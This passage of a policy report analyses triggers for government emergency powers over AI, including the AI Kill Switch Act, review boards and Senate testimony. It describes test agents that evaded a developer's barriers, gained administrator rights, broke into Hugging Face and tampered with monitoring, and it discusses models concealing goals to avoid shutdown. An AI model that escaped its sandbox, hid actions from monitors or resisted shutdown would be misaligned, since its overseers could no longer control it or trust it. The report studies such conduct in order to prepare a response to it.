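A statute could also state that classifying an event for emergency purposes does not determine fault. Under a similar rule in accident law, neither side may use an NTSB report as evidence in a civil suit for damages. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), the EU's code of practice does not treat an incident report as an admission of wrongdoing. Such rules would prevent the classification from being used in court, though companies could still use it in press statements. Whoever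 classifies the event should also be independent of the developer, which would have an interest in the outcome.

### Triggers based on effects or on conduct

An effects-based trigger avoids most of these disputes. Officials do not have to identify an AI system or decide what anyone intended, and the same rule covers hackers, worms and faulty updates. The trigger also applies early for the victim of an intrusion, because unauthorised access is itself an effect. Hugging Face, for example, could have qualified for help under PPD-41 from the first day.

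An effects-based trigger may work too late inside a developer's own systems. Agents that leave one another notes on a server have not yet hurt anyone, so a threshold high enough to exclude trivial events would also exclude those notes. A third kind of trigger depends on what a system does. Public health law has long used a similar trigger. The World Health Organization's rules require a country to report even a single case of smallpox, whether or not anyone released the virus on purpose.

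*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to AI. Its framework uses eight criteria to sort incidents into those that need international coordination ("escalate"), support or shared information ("alert"), or no international response ("discard"). AI must have contributed to the event, and no exclusion, such as the one for military systems, can apply. Three types of event then trigger escalation even if nobody has been hurt: a model helps someone with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, its weights leave the developer's control, or the developer loses control of the model. The other criteria cover shared causes, severity of harm, spread across borders, reversibility and near misses.

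The researchers tried the framework on ten incidents. Five resulted in escalation, two resulted in alerts and three were discarded. The framework worked best on sudden, severe events in which AI's role was easy to identify. The one loss-of-control case, involving a misaligned autonomous agent, resulted in only an alert, although loss of developer control is supposed to trigger immediate escalation. Officials who adopted that trigger would need a much clearer idea of what counts as losing control.

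Another criterion is to group incidents that share a root cause, as EU rules require of financial firms. This would have been useful at OpenAI, where the same package server was involved in the notes in May, the agents' route to the internet, their administrator rights in June and the server crash in July. Each looked manageable alone, but together they showed agents repeatedly getting round the same barrier.

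Gomez and colleagues point out that a trigger is useless if nobody has the data to apply it. Hugging Face could tell that an AI agent had broken in, but not that a developer had lost control of it. OpenAI had evidence of unauthorised conduct weeks earlier. Conduct-based triggers therefore suit developers best, and effects-based triggers suit victims and the officials who help them. Together they would achieve most of what a separate category is meant to. They would also cover a criminal's agent that gets past a developer's controls, which calls for much the same first steps.

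The main risk of conduct-based triggers is that they would raise too many alarms, because models often cheat on tests. Legislators could limit the triggers to conduct that crosses a boundary, such as entering someone else's computers, evading monitoring or resisting an instruction to stop.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, already combines both kinds of trigger. It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to restrict or shut down an AI system. The published draft is dated 13 July, the day Hugging Face locked out the last agents and more than a week before the public learned whose agents they were.

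The Secretary, acting through the head of CISA and after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, would first have to determine that a "covered incident" had occurred. Any of four events would qualify:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The system does something that its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
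- The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

Only the second event requires harm. Under the bill's wording, an agent that hid a single command from a monitor could qualify, although the sponsors' announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted W. Lieu, 2026), refers to systems that can cause catastrophic harm. As a safeguard, any order must be proportionate to the incident.

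A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and records, and government inspectors could check that it had complied. It could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and could go to a federal appeals court within 60 days, but asking for reconsideration would not suspend the order. Disobeying could cost up to $20 million a day. These powers would provide much more of what responders lacked in July than a criminal investigation would.

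The definitions might nevertheless exclude much of the July intrusion. All four events must occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the agents were taking a structured test. The government could reply that Hugging Face's servers were not part of the test, but the bill does not define structured testing, so OpenAI could argue that the exclusion applies. SB 53's exception is narrower, because it covers only tests designed to elicit deception.

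The bill also applies to companies that offer "such technology" to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. OpenAI had never offered anyone the research model behind most of the intrusion, so it could argue that the bill covered GPT-5.6 Sol at most. The Secretary could change these definitions by regulation.

OpenAI could also argue that the loss-of-control clause does not apply because it wanted its agents to score well, and they pursued that goal by unintended means. The government could respond that the clause's examples include altering safety restrictions without authorisation. A clearer text would refer to harmful means as well as unintended goals.

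### Other designs

Several bills would create bodies to investigate or advise. Johnson (2026), in *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*, reported that Senator Ed Markey proposed a federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks and failures of oversight at companies like OpenAI. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*, reported a separate proposal in November, which came amid a series of technology outages and would also introduce safeguards for the federal government's own AI agents. A bill from the U.S. Senate (2026) would set up an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board, with members chosen by officials including the heads of CISA, the National Security Agency and the Treasury, as well as outside experts.

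Like the NTSB after a crash, a review board can start work without deciding whether an event was an attack or an accident. But it mostly examines past events, so it would complement a power to stop a model but could not replace it.

Gruetzemacher covers stopping AI systems, but only in disasters where regaining control would be extremely costly. For accidental incidents, the framework recommends circuit-breakers, which are automatic interventions prepared in advance, like those that halt trading when a stock market falls too fast. For adversarial incidents, it recommends measures that officials authorise step by step. The mildest include closer monitoring and isolating particular systems. At the most severe level, officials would shut down power and other critical infrastructure, accepting catastrophic damage to prevent human extinction.

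The framework doesn't cover detection and verification, although responders need to know which type of incident is under way to choose between circuit-breakers and escalation. Its advice on ending a response is more useful: responders should remove the threat before they relax containment, because otherwise the same conditions return. OpenAI did the reverse when it resumed testing on 7 July with agents that still looked for ways out.

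China has placed AI within its general emergency system. According to Zhang and colleagues, the national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. The country's Emergency Response Law divides emergency work into four phases, which are prevention and preparation, monitoring for warning signs, response, and rebuilding. In September 2025 a national standards committee issued a guide that applies these phases to generative AI services. It sorts incidents into ten categories, including AI-generated cyberattacks and tampering with models, and into four levels of severity.

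This design includes AI by name among hazards without creating a separate system for it. But the guide addresses companies that provide AI services, so it may not cover an internal test of an unreleased model. Zhang and colleagues also judge that Chinese rules mainly address harmful content and security, and that measures to prevent catastrophes remain underdeveloped.

| Design | Trigger | Power or action | Dependence on cause |
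|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Resistance to shutdown, concealment, an unintended goal, or severe unintended harm | Order to restrict or shut down a model | Partial, because two of the triggers depend on what the developer or operator intended |
| Review boards | AI-driven hacks in Markey's bill, cyber and AI incidents in the bipartisan one | Investigation or review | Slight, because a review can start before anyone knows the cause |
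| Gomez and colleagues | Dangerous conduct, severe harm across borders, or a near miss | Advice to escalate, alert or discard | AI must have contributed, but nobody has to prove intent |
| Gruetzemacher | Loss of control that is extremely costly to reverse | Circuit-breakers or step-by-step escalation | High, because the type of incident determines the measures |
| China's guide | An incident in one of ten categories, at one of four levels | Guidance to providers for all four phases | Partial, because some categories describe causes |

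### What witnesses told the Senate

A Senate subcommittee on disaster management, chaired by Hawley, held the hearing on 30 September. The witnesses spoke more about preventing incidents and paying for them than about emergency powers, but some of their evidence is relevant to whether any trigger could work.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, expected future swarms of agents to be hundreds of times larger than the one that attacked Hugging Face. That would mean hundreds of thousands of agents, far too many for staff to follow by reading messages. He wanted Congress to make developers disclose to third parties their incident logs and the amount of computing power they devote to research on keeping models under control.

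Marius Hobbhahn, chief executive of Apollo Research, warned that future models could hide their goals to avoid being shut down. A trigger based on conduct would then miss the most dangerous cases, because nobody would see the conduct. Hobbhahn's main proposal was "embedded evaluations", in which independent researchers work inside a developer with the same access as its employees. The outside investigation of the July intrusion supports this proposal, because investigators found the tampering through their access to the agents' transcripts.

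Paul Ohm, the law professor who had compared the agents to employees, told the senators that AI agents were exposing gaps in the laws that protect people and infrastructure from cyberattacks. He mostly proposed remedies that would compensate victims, including a right for consumers to sue developers and deployers under the CFAA over attacks by agents, and strict liability for serious injuries and deaths linked to such attacks. Strict liability would give developers a reason to stop a suspicious run early, but it would not give officials the power to stop one.

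### Where the bills stand

Congress has not passed any of these bills. Eleven AI bills cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The AI Kill Switch Act was introduced in the House on 23 July as H.R. 9917, and no action on it had been reported by early December. Its Republican sponsor, Nathaniel Moran, now co-chairs a House AI safety caucus that began in November with 26 members, seven of them Republicans (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*).

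White reports in *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents* that members of the House subcommittee that heard Chilson in December indicated that current law may already provide suitable means of enforcement. Burlison also doubted the value of a regulation that takes two or three years to write while the technology changes. That is a reason to define triggers by conduct and effects, which change more slowly than the design of AI models.

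Democrats on the committee promised investigations and new rules once they take control of the House in January. Three representatives have also published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which would require developers to publish and enforce safety frameworks and disclose how they use AI in their research. Like the Hawley-Murphy bill, the pending bills will lapse in early January unless Congress passes them first, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.
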